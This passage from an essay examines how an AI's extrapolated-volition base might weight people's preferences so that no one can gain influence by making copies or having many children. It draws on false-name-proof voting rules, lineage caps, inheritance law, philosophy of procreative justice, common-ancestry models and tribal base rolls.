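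Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe earlier work on choosing a set of items, where each voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. Only two rules for this treat the items alike, allow every possible set, and are safe against both repeated votes and lying. One includes an item if at least one person wants it, and the other includes it only if everyone does. Requiring unanimity somewhat resembles CEV, though Yudkowsky didn't ask for perfect agreement. Under strict unanimity, a single Dr. Evil who wanted humanity dead could stop the AI from preventing it, even without any copies of himself.

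The outlook improves if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, consider two options and a cost $c$ for each extra vote, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If $x_A$ people vote for A and a smaller but nonzero number $x_B$ vote for B, the best safe rule chooses A with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

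Each extra vote costs $c$ and raises the chance of winning by at most $c$, so nobody profits from buying one. At a cost of 0.15, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extend the approach to arbitrary costs and find that even small costs are enough to avoid some of the negative results.

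This supports Dearnaley's decision to treat children and copies differently. If the burden of raising a child is a thousandth of the value a parent places on control over the AI, a lead of 500 votes decides the outcome, and the rule is close to ordinary majority voting. If the burden of making a compressed copy is a trillionth of that value, 7 billion people would outvote one Dr. Evil with a probability of only about 50.7%. The exact figures are guesses, but the stakes in CEV are so high that the burden of making almost any copy would be small by comparison.

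The case for children is weaker, however, when a group shares the burden of adding votes. Suppose that a vote is tied with two voters on each side, and that adding a vote takes 0.15 from the voter who adds it. If A's two supporters each add one, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 and loses 0.15. Neither would have profited by adding a vote alone. A religious community with large families is in much the same position, since each couple raises its own children and every believer benefits from the added influence.

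Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that is safe against such coalitions, but it often goes against the majority. When the cost is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters favor A, it does so at least 40% of the time in very large elections. At a cost of 0.01, this rises to 49%.

A designer could settle for limiting false names rather than removing the incentive to use them. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* takes this approach. It models each voter as drawing a random number of identities and looks for a statistical way to judge whether the outcome is still correct. That may be good enough when a few people vote five times, but is unlikely to help if one person can vote a trillion times.

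All of these results assume that the rule has no information about where the voters came from. If the AI could trace each copy to its original, it could give Dr. Evil's archive one vote and then take a majority vote as usual, without penalizing people who merely agree.

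## A fixed share for each founder's family, children included

An AI that could trace every copy to its original could also trace every child to its parents. It could then apply the suggestion from *Ideas wanted* that people divide their vote with each copy they make, and extend it to children. Everyone who has one vote today would keep it until they made a copy. If copies start out with their originals' opinions, the political balance would shift only when somebody changed their mind.

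Dividing a family's fixed share among its members would prevent a lineage from gaining influence by adding members, while the waiting period for copies that another commenter suggested would only delay it. Division might also remove a source of conflict. One participant compared unlimited copying to an ethnic group having more children than its neighbors, but a thousand times faster, and remarked that the slow version already makes people kill each other. If a birth reduced only the weight of the baby's own relatives, the neighbors would have less to fear from it.

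### Dividing weight at every birth

For CEV, the base date is "today". Everyone alive on that date becomes a founder with one unit of weight, including babies if the designers follow Arbital. The choice of date greatly affects some families' weight. A family with two parents and twelve children on that date would start with fourteen units, while a couple who had twelve children afterwards would never have more than two units in their family.

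The comment doesn't explain how two parents should share their weight with a child, or what happens when they have another. If each parent starts with one unit and gives every new baby half of what they still hold, the first child gets one unit in total, the second gets half a unit, and the twelfth gets 1/2,048. The eldest would then count about two thousand times as much as the youngest, which hardly anyone would want.

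A rule that one could call the descent split avoids this by dividing the parents' weight again at each birth. A parent of $k$ children keeps $1/(1+k)$ of their weight and passes $1/(1+k)$ to each child. With twelve children, each parent keeps 1/13 and each child gets 1/13 from both parents, so the family's total is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{13} + 12 \times \frac{2}{13} = \frac{26}{13} = 2$$

The siblings are now equal, but each new baby takes weight from the older children. The eldest has one unit as an only child, 2/3 of a unit after the second birth, and 2/13 after the twelfth. Anyone who becomes a parent divides their weight in the same way, so a person's weight depends on the size of every family they descend from since the base date. If the grandparents had another child, the weight of their existing grandchildren would fall too.

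The descent split has one practical advantage: nobody has to decide which family a child belongs to, because each parent divides only their own weight. If a man has two children with each of two women, he keeps a fifth of a unit and passes a fifth to each of his four children. Each woman keeps a third and passes a third to each of her two. Each child then has 8/15 of a unit, and the seven people's weights still total three units.

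### Four rules and ten families

The descent split sets each person's weight directly. Other rules set a total for the lineage, which its members then share. If a lineage has $n$ members, three simple choices for its total weight $W$ are

$$W_{\text{threshold}} = \min(n, c), \qquad W_{\text{fixed}} = s, \qquad W_{\text{power}} = n^{a} \quad (0 < a < 1)$$

Under the threshold rule, each member adds a full unit of weight until the lineage has $c$ members, and further members add nothing. A fixed lineage share stays at $s$ however many members the lineage has. Under the power rule, the lineage's total weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With $a = 1/2$, the total is the square root of the number of members.

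Suppose ten couples, each treated as one founder for simplicity, have all their children after the base date. Nine have two children each, and the tenth has twenty. If we ignore marriages between the families for now, the nine smaller families have four members each and the tenth has 22, for a total of 58 people.

| Rule | Weight of each smaller family | Weight of the tenth family | Tenth family's share of the total |
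|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 4 | 22 | 37.9% |
| Square root | 2 | 4.69 | 20.7% |
| Threshold of six | 4 | 6 | 14.3% |
| Fixed share | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Descent split | 2 | 2 | 10% |

With fixed shares, each member of the tenth family has 1/22 of a share and everyone else has 1/4, so everyone else counts five and a half times as much. The gap is wider under the descent split, where each child in the tenth family has 2/21 of a unit and each child elsewhere has 2/3, seven times as much.

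The rules also differ in how much weight the tenth family would gain from another child. It would gain a full unit under the headcount rule, about a tenth of a unit under the square-root rule, and nothing under the others.

If a lineage's weight were the square root of its number of members, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would have a combined weight of one million, about 0.014% of the total if the other 7 billion people each had a weight of one. But he could still outweigh everyone else by making about 49 billion billion copies. The power rule therefore discounts large lineages without capping them, since a cap has to hold however many members a lineage has.

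The threshold rule is gentler on ordinary families. With a threshold of six, a couple with four children or fewer loses nothing. But this protection lasts only a generation or so if the AI keeps counting descendants from the same founders. If a couple has two children, who each have two of their own, the third grandchild brings the lineage to seven. Once nearly every lineage has passed the threshold, the rule becomes a fixed share, because each of those lineages gets the same total. To keep protecting small families, the designers would have to count each couple and their children separately, but then a large clan could gain weight through its many small households.

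All three formulas also give a lineage more weight if it can pass as more than one family. Under the square root, the tenth family would have 6.63 units instead of 4.69 if it passed as two families of eleven. Under the threshold rule, it could recover all 22 units by passing as four families. With fixed shares, a family would gain another whole share for every extra founder it registered, so it would have a strong incentive to forge the list drawn up on the base date.

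### Division by branch and by head

Lawyers have long called these two ways of counting a family per stirpes, or by branch, and per capita, or by head. Suppose a widow leaves her estate to her descendants, and her son and daughter have both died before her. The son left one child and the daughter left five. Under a strict per stirpes division, the son's child takes half of the estate and the daughter's children take a tenth each. Under a per capita division, each of the six grandchildren takes a sixth.

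Headcount weighting divides influence per capita among all living people, while a fixed lineage share divides it per stirpes, with each founder at the head of a branch. The designers still have to decide how to divide each lineage's share among its members. If every member gets an equal part, as in the ten-family example, the daughter's branch of the widow's family has five sixths of the family's influence, and her children gain at their cousin's expense. People who want their own branch to prevail still have a reason to have more children, although they can never gain more than the family's share.

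The descent split removes this contest between cousins by dividing weight per stirpes in every generation, so nobody's weight shrinks because an aunt has many children. But each large family in a line of descent further reduces the weight of its descendants, and some people may end up with very little.

Inheritance law also has a reason to divide by branch that may not apply to CEV. The grandchildren inherit the widow's estate through their relation to her, so it makes sense to ask whose place each has taken. It is much less clear that a person's claim to influence an AI comes through their grandmother, and under headcount weighting people have that claim because they are alive.

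### When someone dies

The base described on Arbital excludes the dead, so the weighting rule determines who gains weight when someone dies. With fixed lineage shares, the whole gain goes to the dead person's surviving relatives, who divide the same total among fewer people, whereas under headcount weighting everyone's fraction of the total rises slightly. The last living descendant of one founder would therefore have as much weight as another lineage of thousands. This resembles a tontine, an old investment scheme in which the survivors took over the income of members who died.

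If a lineage dies out, its share can disappear. Only the ratios between weights matter, so this has the same effect as dividing the share among the remaining lineages in proportion to their existing shares.

Deaths can also shift weight between families of different sizes. When all the parents in the example have died, the tenth family has 20 of the 38 survivors. Its share rises from 37.9% to 52.6% by headcount, from 20.7% to 26% under the square-root rule, and from 14.3% to 25% with a threshold of six. With fixed shares, it stays at 10%.

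The descent split needs a more careful rule for when parents die. If the weight they kept for themselves vanishes, the smaller families lose a third of their weight, because each parent of two had kept a third of a unit, while each parent of twenty had kept only 1/21. The tenth family's share therefore rises to 13.7%, and it would keep rising if later generations had families of the same sizes. To hold the family at 10%, the rule must pass the parents' remaining weight to their own children. Each of the twenty then has a tenth of a unit, while each child in the smaller families has a whole one. If someone dies without children, their weight could go to their siblings' branches.

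Not everyone would accept that weight should pass down the family. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) defend a left-libertarian view on which everyone has an equal claim to natural resources and to whatever earlier generations abandoned. They argue that the dead have no rights, and so no right to leave anything to anyone. If the AI treated weight this way, it would divide a dead person's weight equally among the living. In the ten-family example, this would raise the tenth family's share under the descent split to 25.6% in one generation. Repeating it would bring the result ever closer to headcount.

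Steiner and Vallentyne allow living people to make transfers that take effect at death, so a parent could presumably pass on weight that way. But both also accept taxes on gifts that upset people's equal starting positions, and a full unit of weight for an only child would be such a gift if other children each had a tenth of a unit.

### Parents as the source of their children's shares

The best moral argument for dividing parents' weight starts from the idea that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. Many egalitarians think inequalities are unfair when they come from bad luck but may be fair when they come from choice. The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski applied this to families in *Equal Justice* (1991), writing that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control" (quoted in Elford 2023, *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*). He asked what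 right two people had to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share by having a child. Headcount weighting seems open to the same complaint, since each birth reduces everyone else's fraction of the total.

Steiner and Vallentyne support this conclusion with a small example. Two people have 60 units of natural resources, so each has a right to 30. If one of them uses up 20 units, he can't demand that they divide the remaining 40 equally, because his right was to an equal starting share and he has already used most of it. Now suppose he instead creates a third person, who they assume for simplicity arrives fully grown. The other original person still has a right to 30 units, and the newcomer has a right to the same starting share as everyone else, so the creator must hand over all 30 of his units. If the third person had appeared through natural forces, each of the three would have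 had a right to 20.

This supports the idea that a birth shouldn't reduce other families' shares, but not the descent split. The parent gives the child a whole share and keeps nothing. In CEV, a couple with two children would give up both their units, and each child would count as much as any other.

A third child causes a more serious problem, because the child has the same right to a whole unit but the parents have none left. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that other people must provide a child's share if nobody can make the parents do so. The tenth couple could therefore supply two units, and everyone else would owe the couple's children the other eighteen. If the AI created those eighteen units, the family would have 20 of a total of 38, or 52.6%. That is more than the 37.9% it had by headcount, because all the parents have given up their weight. Under this argument, a family's total stays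 constant only if it has at most one child per parent, which is when a cap is least needed.

Steiner and Vallentyne also reject the idea that justice holds between groups. Suppose a generation of ten people comes before a generation of twenty. The philosopher Axel Gosseries tentatively suggested that each generation could use half of the world's resources. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that each of the thirty people has an equal claim, so the first generation may use only a third. A fixed lineage share seems open to the same objection, since it gives a family of four the same weight as a family of 22.

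Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, gives an earlier example that is closer to the Dr. Evil case. Someone clones millions of people whose lives are barely worth living, and if everyone had to help bring the clones up to an equal position, everyone would become poor. Vallentyne finds it very implausible that people are free to do this, so he concludes that whoever creates people must cover the costs that those people's claims to equality impose on others.

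However, he holds that these burdens should fall on the creator or on other people, not on the person created. Dr. Evil would then have to give up a trillion units of weight, but he has only one. Taking that one away might punish him, but it wouldn't determine how much the AI should count the copies. A fixed share determines this by placing the burden on the copies.

Someone who favors fixed shares could reply that a child has no claim to a particular amount of weight. Children need food and schooling, which an AI could provide even if their wishes had little weight. Under this reply, no one else has to supply the missing units, but the original argument is also undermined, because if the child has no claim to a share, the parents have no duty to supply one. The case for the cap then depends on protecting other people's influence from dilution, which is a strong reason to cap the weight of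 a trillion copies but a much weaker reason to reduce the weight of nine siblings in a world of billions.

### The benefits of other people's children

Elford separates two ideas. The first is that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. The second is that people have a claim against burdens others impose on them. Headcount weighting does well by the first standard, because everyone still has equal weight after each birth. An opponent has to rely on the second and show that people have a right to keep their present fraction of the total weight. It is hard to see where such a right would come from, since that fraction already depends on how many children other people's parents had.

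The philosopher Serena Olsaretti makes a related point, which Elford also discusses. Even if people should bear the consequences of their choices, someone has to decide what those consequences should be. A reckless motorcyclist who crashes might have to pay for her treatment, but it doesn't follow that passers-by may leave her at the roadside or take her motorcycle. Olsaretti calls a rule that settles such questions a principle of stakes. Similarly, parents' choice to have a child may explain why they should give up money and free time, but it doesn't show that they should also lose influence over an AI. In the abstract of *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti rejects various possible justifications for making parents pay the full costs of their children.

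Paula Casal and Andrew Williams take a position between hers and Rakowski's. They generally think that a child's share of resources should come from the parents, which partly supports dividing weight within families, but they also consider whether the child benefits or harms other people. In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995; abstract on PhilArchive), they argue that justice may require taxing parents who threaten to produce a public bad, but need not require subsidizing parents who produce a public good. On this view, cutting a family's weight would require evidence that its children left other people worse off overall. Dr. Evil's archive would clearly meet that test, but a family with six children might not.

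Olsaretti puts more emphasis on the benefits, observing in *Justice and the costs of children* (2015) that any society depends on people having and raising children. In *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, Bou-Habib and Olsaretti quote the economist Nancy Folbre's examples of who gains: employers get productive workers, neighbors get law-abiding citizens, and the elderly get pensions funded by younger people's taxes. If everyone benefits, it seems fair for everyone to share the costs.

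Suppose an eleventh couple joins the ten families and has no children. With fixed shares, the two of them have as much weight as the 22 members of the tenth family, even though that family's taxes may one day pay for the couple's pensions. Each partner has eleven times the weight of each person in the tenth family. Under headcount weighting, all 24 people would count equally.

This example is a problem for defenders of fixed shares, but it doesn't settle the matter. The arguments about public benefits concern money, and society could repay parents with money too, for example by funding schools and child allowances. Extra weight would be a strange repayment, because it would go to the child and not to the parents who did the work. Some philosophers also doubt the underlying principle. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, a reply to Olsaretti, notes disputes over whether people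 owe something for benefits they never asked for, and whether the principle applies to parents.

Bou-Habib and Olsaretti consider another objection, that a country can get workers through immigration instead. About 254,000 children were born in Australia in 1996, and in 2014, when they turned 18, the country admitted around 125,000 skilled immigrants. It could have relied more on immigrants and less on births, perhaps at a lower cost to taxpayers. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti argue that parents would still have a claim to support. The objection is weak for CEV anyway, because the extrapolation base covers the whole world. It already includes people who immigrate to Australia, and somebody had to raise them too.

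Even if society needs children, it may not need every child that people choose to have. In *Children as Public Goods*, Shields (2025) argues that non-parents owe a share only of the cost of producing the cheapest substantial public good without violating anyone's rights. If parents could make others pay for any number of children, they could increase other people's duties whenever they liked, which Shields thinks would give them too much power.

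Bou-Habib and Olsaretti compare parents to workers who could produce something more cheaply at night. The workers have a strong interest in working during the day, so the people who benefit can't insist on paying only the night price. Parents likewise have a strong interest in choosing the size of their family. Shields replies that nobody is stopping parents from having more children, and that the dispute is over whether other people, who have important projects of their own, must help pay for those children. According to Shields, Bou-Habib and Olsaretti accept some limit based on family size.

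Shields's argument fits the threshold rule better than a fixed share. If society needed about two children per couple, the designers could set the threshold at four, to cover the parents and two children. The tenth family would then have four units out of 40, or 10%, the same as with fixed shares. A childless couple would have two units, half as much as the family of 22, whereas fixed shares would give them equal amounts. The parents of twenty could no longer reduce other people's influence by having more children, but they would get credit for the children that society needed. Nobody could say which two of the twenty children society needed, so all 22 members of the family would have to share the four units.

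## How a lineage would be defined

The ten-family example ignored marriages between the families. Suppose one of the tenth couple's twenty children marries a child of the first couple, and they have a daughter. Under fixed shares, she takes a fifth of the first family's share, since that family now has five members, and 1/23 of the tenth family's. Her total is about 0.24 of a share, more than either parent has. All the weights still add up to ten shares, but the tenth couple and their descendants now hold 1.2 shares, which is over their limit of one, because the daughter brings in weight from the first family.

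### How quickly families merge

A person's ancestors double with each generation back, from two parents to four grandparents to eight great-grandparents. *Zen and deep evolution* calculates that, at 25 years to a generation, the family tree of someone of European descent has about 1.1 trillion places a thousand years back, when only some 50 million people lived in Europe. The same people must therefore fill many places in that tree and appear in other people's trees too.

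In 1999, the statistician Joseph Chang calculated how long ago the most recent common ancestor of everyone in a population lived. He assumed that the population has a constant size $N$ and that every man is equally likely to have children with any woman of his generation. Under these assumptions, that ancestor lived about $\log_2 N$ generations ago. For a million people, that is 20 generations, or about 500 years, as Olson explains in *Research on Ancestry*. For a billion people, it is 30 generations.

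People mostly have children with someone who lives nearby and speaks their language. To allow for this, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built two models with barriers between populations. The simpler one divided the world into ten populations. People mated at random within each population, and neighboring populations exchanged one pair of migrants per generation. The total population stayed at 250 million, roughly the world's population in AD 1, and a generation lasted 30 years.

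The more detailed model was a computer simulation of continents, countries and towns. Each person had one chance to leave their birthplace. They could move to any town in the same country, were less likely to move to a distant country than a near one, and could reach another continent only through particular ports. Generations overlapped, and the birth rate on each continent followed historical estimates.

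*Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006) gives the dates from both models and from Chang's original calculation. The last column shows the identical-ancestors date, when everyone alive was an ancestor of either everyone living today or no one living today.

| Model | Most recent common ancestor | Identical-ancestors date |
|---|---|---|
| Random mating | about AD 1100 | about AD 400 |
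| Ten populations | 300 BC | about 3000 BC |
| Continents, countries and towns | AD 55 | about 2000 BC |
| The same, with very conservative settings | 1415 BC | 5353 BC |

These dates depend on guesses about migration. Rohde and his co-authors call the ten-population estimates "extremely tentative" in a passage quoted in *Most recent common ancestor of living humans lived in 300BC* (Dienekes 2004). Tasmania is the hardest case, because rising seas may have isolated it from 9,000–12,000 years ago until Europeans colonized it in 1803. *Why we look different despite having identical ancestors* explains that the identical-ancestors date would then have to be earlier than the isolation. The common ancestor could still be recent, since all living descendants of native Tasmanians also have European or mainland Australian ancestors.

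The models may have allowed too little mixing. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live*, the anthropologist Hawks thinks their migration rates were probably conservative, because geneticists have since found many more signs of contact between continents. *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe* finds that any two people from across Europe are certain to share many genetic ancestors from the last 2,500 years.

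The same merging will happen to founders listed today. Hawks estimates that if the population stays near eight billion, at least one person alive now will be an ancestor of everyone in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. This assumes random mating, and barriers could make it take several times as long. Once it happens, that founder's lineage will include all of humanity, so no rule can give it less than 100% of the weight. Overlap becomes a problem much earlier, because someone born five generations after the base date can descend from 32 founders, and someone born ten generations after it from 1,024.

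### Descent through one parent

Many clan systems avoid overlap by tracing descent through only one parent. Children belong to their mother's clan in a matrilineal system and to their father's in a patrilineal one. Horse breeders also track such lines. *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse* describes stallion lines and dam lines, which run only through males and only through females, respectively.

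Everyone has one mother, so descent through mothers would put each person in exactly one lineage. These lineages would also stay separate far into the past. Using mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, geneticists have estimated that the female lines of all living people meet between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago.

However, if descent were traced through mothers, a man who had two children with each of ten women would add twenty people to the women's lineages and none to his own. If the children shared his convictions, he would gain influence at the expense of the women's relatives. Descent through fathers would create the same loophole for women, although pregnancy would limit its use unless they hired surrogates. With descent through mothers, the designers would also have to assign each man alive on the base date to a female relative's lineage, because any lineage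 he founded would end when he died.

Many of the women's lines would soon end by chance. If the number of daughters per woman follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, about 37% of the founders will have no daughters, and about 73% of the female lines will end within five generations. Many of those founders will still have living descendants through their sons, but those descendants will count in other lineages.

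One-parent rules can also exclude people who have spent their whole lives in a community. Under a 1939 ordinance, Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, accepted as members the children of men who married outsiders but not those of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, challenged the rule because it excluded her children, who had grown up in the Pueblo. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't bring the case in federal court.

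Tracing descent through only one parent produces separate lineages, but it ignores half of all parents, so it is a poor way to stop people from gaining influence by having children.

### Fractions of descent

The designers could instead count a child as half a member of each parent's lineage. Conservation biologists use fractions like these to see how much each founder has contributed to a captive population. A founder's contribution, $p_i$, is the probability that a gene picked at random from the population came from founder $i$, as *Inbreeding and pedigree analysis of the European red dairy cattle* explains. Lacy (1989), in *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees*, introduced a way to summarize these contributions as a number of founder equivalents:

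$$f_e = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A population with a value of 8 should be about as genetically diverse as one descended from eight founders who all contributed equally. Ten founders who contribute equally give a value of 10, but if one of them contributes almost everything, the value is close to 1.

Suppose Ada and Ben have a daughter, Cora, and a son, Dan. Cora and her husband Emil have one child, Gail. Dan and his wife Fay have two, Hugo and Jane. Gail marries her cousin Hugo, and they have two children, while Jane and her husband Max have one. We can treat Ada, Ben, Emil, Fay and Max as the founders. Suppose also that only the three children in the youngest generation are still alive.

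A great-grandparent normally accounts for an eighth of a child's descent. But Ada accounts for a quarter of the descent of Gail and Hugo's children, because she is their great-grandmother through both Cora and Dan.

| Founder | Each of Gail and Hugo's two children | Jane's child | Total for the three children | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/24 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/24 |
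| Emil | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 4/24 |
| Fay | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6/24 |
| Max | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/24 |

The number of founder equivalents is

$$f_e = \frac{576}{25+25+16+36+16} = \frac{576}{118} \approx 4.88$$

This is close to five, so headcount weighting would treat these founders almost equally. It is much less equal in the ten-family example, where the tenth couple's children have 20/38 of the weight after the parents die, and the ten founding couples are equivalent to only 3.3 equally weighted couples. With Dr. Evil's archive in the base, 7 billion founders are equivalent to about 1.01 equally weighted founders.

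Breeders can even out founders' contributions by deciding which animals breed, whereas a lineage cap would let people have as many children as they liked and adjust the weights instead. For example, the AI could give each founder one unit of weight and divide it among the living descendants in proportion to their descent from that founder. Jane's child has a fifth of the three children's total descent from Ada, and so would get a fifth of Ada's unit. Across all five founders, Jane's child would get 1.73 units and the other two children 1.63 each.

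Fractions remain useful after families have merged. In a 2003 simulation, Rohde found that a present-day Japanese person would trace 88.4% of their ancestry in 5000 BC to Japan and only 0.00049% to Norway, even though Japanese and Norwegian people shared nearly all their ancestors from that time. Among people who intermarry freely, the fractions gradually even out, because each child has the average of its parents' fractions. They would end up with nearly equal weight, and the cap would mainly affect groups that kept to themselves. In the closed community of a thousand people with six children per couple, each person in the fifteenth generation would have about a 14-millionth of an outsider's weight.

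Dividing each founder's unit in proportion to descent has a serious flaw, though, because cloning one descendant would shift weight away from her relatives. If someone made a trillion clones of Jane's child, the clones would account for almost all the living descent from Ada, Ben, Fay and Max. Each founder would still have one unit, but the clones would get nearly four of the five units, up from the child's 1.73, and Gail and Hugo's children would have little left except Emil's unit.

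The descent split, under which parents divide their own weight among their children, prevents this if a clone can take weight only from its original. If the parents' remaining weight passes to their children at death, Jane's child has 2 units and the other two children have 1.5 each. A trillion clones of Jane's child would still have 2 units in total. Cousin marriages would not be a problem either, because each parent divides only their own weight.

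Either rule should follow the family tree rather than the DNA that people actually inherit. Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg (2024), in *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations*, use an approximate formula for the probability that an ancestor $k$ generations back left any DNA in a descendant:

$$P_k = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{22 + 33(k-1)}{2^{k-1}}\right) \qquad (k \geq 2)$$

A parent passes on 22 chromosomes, leaving aside the sex chromosomes. Each further generation cuts the inherited DNA into about 33 more pieces but doubles the number of ancestors who could have supplied them. The probability that a descendant inherits any of this DNA from a particular ancestor is 86% at eight generations and only 1.6% at sixteen. If weight followed DNA, most of a founder's distant descendants would drop out of the lineage by chance. Lacy's separate measure, founder genome equivalents, accounts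 for such losses. The losses matter to a zoo that wants to preserve genes, but they have no obvious bearing on how much influence someone should have.

### Who counts as a parent

A family tree is only as accurate and complete as its record of parents. *Genes and queens* says that British aristocrats differ from everyone else only in having kept records of their descent. The designers could create such records for everyone by keeping a register that lists one or more declared parents for each new person.

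In most families, the people who supply the genes also decide to have the child and then raise it. When different people do these things, each could count as the lineage's founder. A genetic founder supplies the genome, a social founder raises the child, and a commissioning founder decides that the child will exist and arranges it. The table shows whose weight a new child would draw on under each of the three repairs if the register listed legal parents.

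| Case | Descent through mothers | Fractions of genetic descent | Register of legal parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Birth mother | Both birth parents | Adoptive parents, once the adoption is legal |
| Egg or sperm donor | Egg donor or birth mother; never a sperm donor | The donor and the other genetic parent | The couple who wanted the child |
| Surrogate carrying a couple's embryo | The surrogate or the woman whose egg it was | The couple | Usually the couple |
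| Clone | Unclear, especially if the original is a man | The original | Whoever registers the clone |
| Edited embryo | The mother | The two genetic parents | The two parents |
| Sponsor of unrelated children | Egg donors or surrogates | Egg and sperm donors | Whoever registers the children |

The last case shows why none of these definitions is good enough. A rich man buys eggs and sperm from strangers, pays surrogates to carry a thousand children, and hires people to raise them to support his cause. Under genetic descent, the children would share the donors' weight. Under a social rule, they would share the weight of the people he hired, and under a register of legal parents, that of anyone he persuaded to sign. Under any of these, he could keep his own unit and gain a thousand supporters. If he were instead registered as the commissioning founder, he and the children would share one unit.

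Weighting by lineage is meant to stop people from gaining influence by creating others, so a created person's weight should come from whoever decided to create them. In most families this rule matches genetic descent, but it handles unusual cases better.

Adoptive parents should give up no weight, because the child already existed. If adoptive parents had to give up weight, a couple could have twelve children, place ten with other families, and recover most of the weight they had given up. An adoption arranged before conception is different, because the adoptive parents may have commissioned the child.

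Sperm and egg donors who help strangers have a wanted child should usually keep their weight too, as should surrogates. But some fertility doctors have used their own sperm and fathered dozens of children. Their patients chose to have a child, but the doctors made themselves the fathers without telling them, so the doctors should give up some weight as well. A woman who becomes pregnant through rape did not choose to conceive, so the child's weight should come from the father.

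Clones should share the weight of the person who ordered them. If they shared the weight of the person cloned, someone could steal a celebrity's cells, make a hundred clones, and leave the celebrity with about a hundredth of a vote.

Edited embryos show that the share of a child's genome someone supplied is a poor measure of their control over how the child turns out. A designer who changes a thousand letters in a genome of 3.2 billion has supplied about 0.00003% of it, but those might include all the letters that affect the child's loyalties. If a movement offers couples free fertility treatment on the condition that they accept its edits, its leaders and the parents have commissioned the child together.

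Deciding how much involvement counts as commissioning is difficult. A grandmother who pays for IVF, a church that praises large families and a government that provides child benefits may all cause births. The designers could count only someone who both made the birth possible and chose the child's parents or traits. The sponsor would meet this test, but the grandmother, the church and the government usually wouldn't.

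A government could meet the commissioning criterion by running a breeding program, but it has no weight to divide. The children's weight would have to come from the officials responsible, who might have only a few units of weight between them, or from citizens, who may have opposed the program. Still, commissioning fits the purpose of a lineage cap best, and genetic parenthood can serve as the default when nobody else was involved.

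### Why start counting today?

A register needs a base date. A base date of 2000 would preserve the gains some groups had made since 1900, as a reader of Wei Dai's story pointed out. But a base date of 1900 would preserve still earlier gains, and the same problem arises for any earlier date.

The choice of date could have large effects. If we ignore migration, using 1900 instead of 2000 would roughly double Europe's weight, because Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and about an eighth in 2000.

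The regress ends if the designers go back past the identical-ancestors date and count every descendant as a full member of a lineage. All living people would then belong to the same lineages, so each founder's share would be divided equally among them, which is headcount weighting. People would still differ in what fraction of their descent comes from each founder, but nobody has the records to calculate those fractions.

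A better answer to the regress is that a cap is meant to remove a reason for creating people and doesn't have to correct the past. No rule adopted now can change why people had children in 1900, and hardly anyone alive then could have been trying to influence an AI. The designers can start from today's population without claiming that every group reached its present size fairly. They should choose a starting date no later than the announcement of the rule, because otherwise people would rush to create new founders before the deadline.

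This answer is less satisfying for a group that lost many of its members to violence. Hawks describes how disease, murder and forced removal devastated the Aboriginal people of Tasmania after British colonists arrived in 1803. A base date of today would make such a group's loss of influence permanent because its lineage share would be fixed, whereas under headcount weighting it could recover some influence by having more children. The designers could give the group's founders extra weight to compensate, but then they would have to judge which historical losses deserved compensation, and the regress would return in another form.

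### Base rolls and blood quantum

Many Native American tribes have long required members to descend from someone on a list of founders. The list, called a base roll, records who belonged to the tribe at some past date. Some tribes also require a minimum blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe. They often calculate it from fractions that officials recorded on the roll.

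To be a citizen of the Cherokee Nation, a person needs only an ancestor, however distant, on the Dawes Rolls, which a federal commission compiled mainly between 1898 and 1907. The rolls listed about 40,000 people for the Cherokee Nation, which now has more than 450,000 citizens. Any group that counts every descendant tends to spread through the surrounding population as its members marry outsiders. *Let My People Go (Home) to Spain*, a model of Jewish identities since 1492, finds that the fraction of people with at least one ancestor from a given group rapidly approaches one.

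A minimum blood quantum has the opposite effect. The Navajo Nation requires one quarter. If someone with only Navajo ancestors marries an outsider, and the next two generations do the same, the grandchildren have a quarter and can enroll, but the great-grandchildren have an eighth and can't. Someone whose grandparents came from four different tribes also couldn't join any tribe that required a half, because they have only a quarter from each, even though all their ancestors were Native American.

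A Navajo citizen with one-quarter Navajo ancestry has the same vote as one with only Navajo ancestors, while a person with one-eighth has no vote. A lineage cap could avoid this cutoff if the AI used fractions of descent to divide weight instead of to decide who belongs. The person with one-eighth would then get some weight from their Navajo founders and the rest from other founders.

But fractions are only as reliable as the original list. The Dawes commissioners put people whom Cherokees had enslaved, and those people's descendants, on a separate Freedmen roll, which didn't record Cherokee ancestry even for people who had some. In 2007, Cherokee voters amended their constitution to require an ancestor on the rolls "by blood", which excluded most of the Freedmen's descendants. A federal court upheld the descendants' right to citizenship in 2017, 110 years after the rolls closed. If the designers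 of an AI used today as the base date, most founders, or their parents, could at least check the founders' entries before the list became final.

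## How much influence large families gain, and whether a cap removes it

A single large family gives little reason to register every founder and every birth, which would be an enormous undertaking. Among 8.2 billion people, roughly the 2025 population, headcount weighting would give a hundred children about 0.000001% of the total weight. A founder would need about 83 million living descendants to have 1%.

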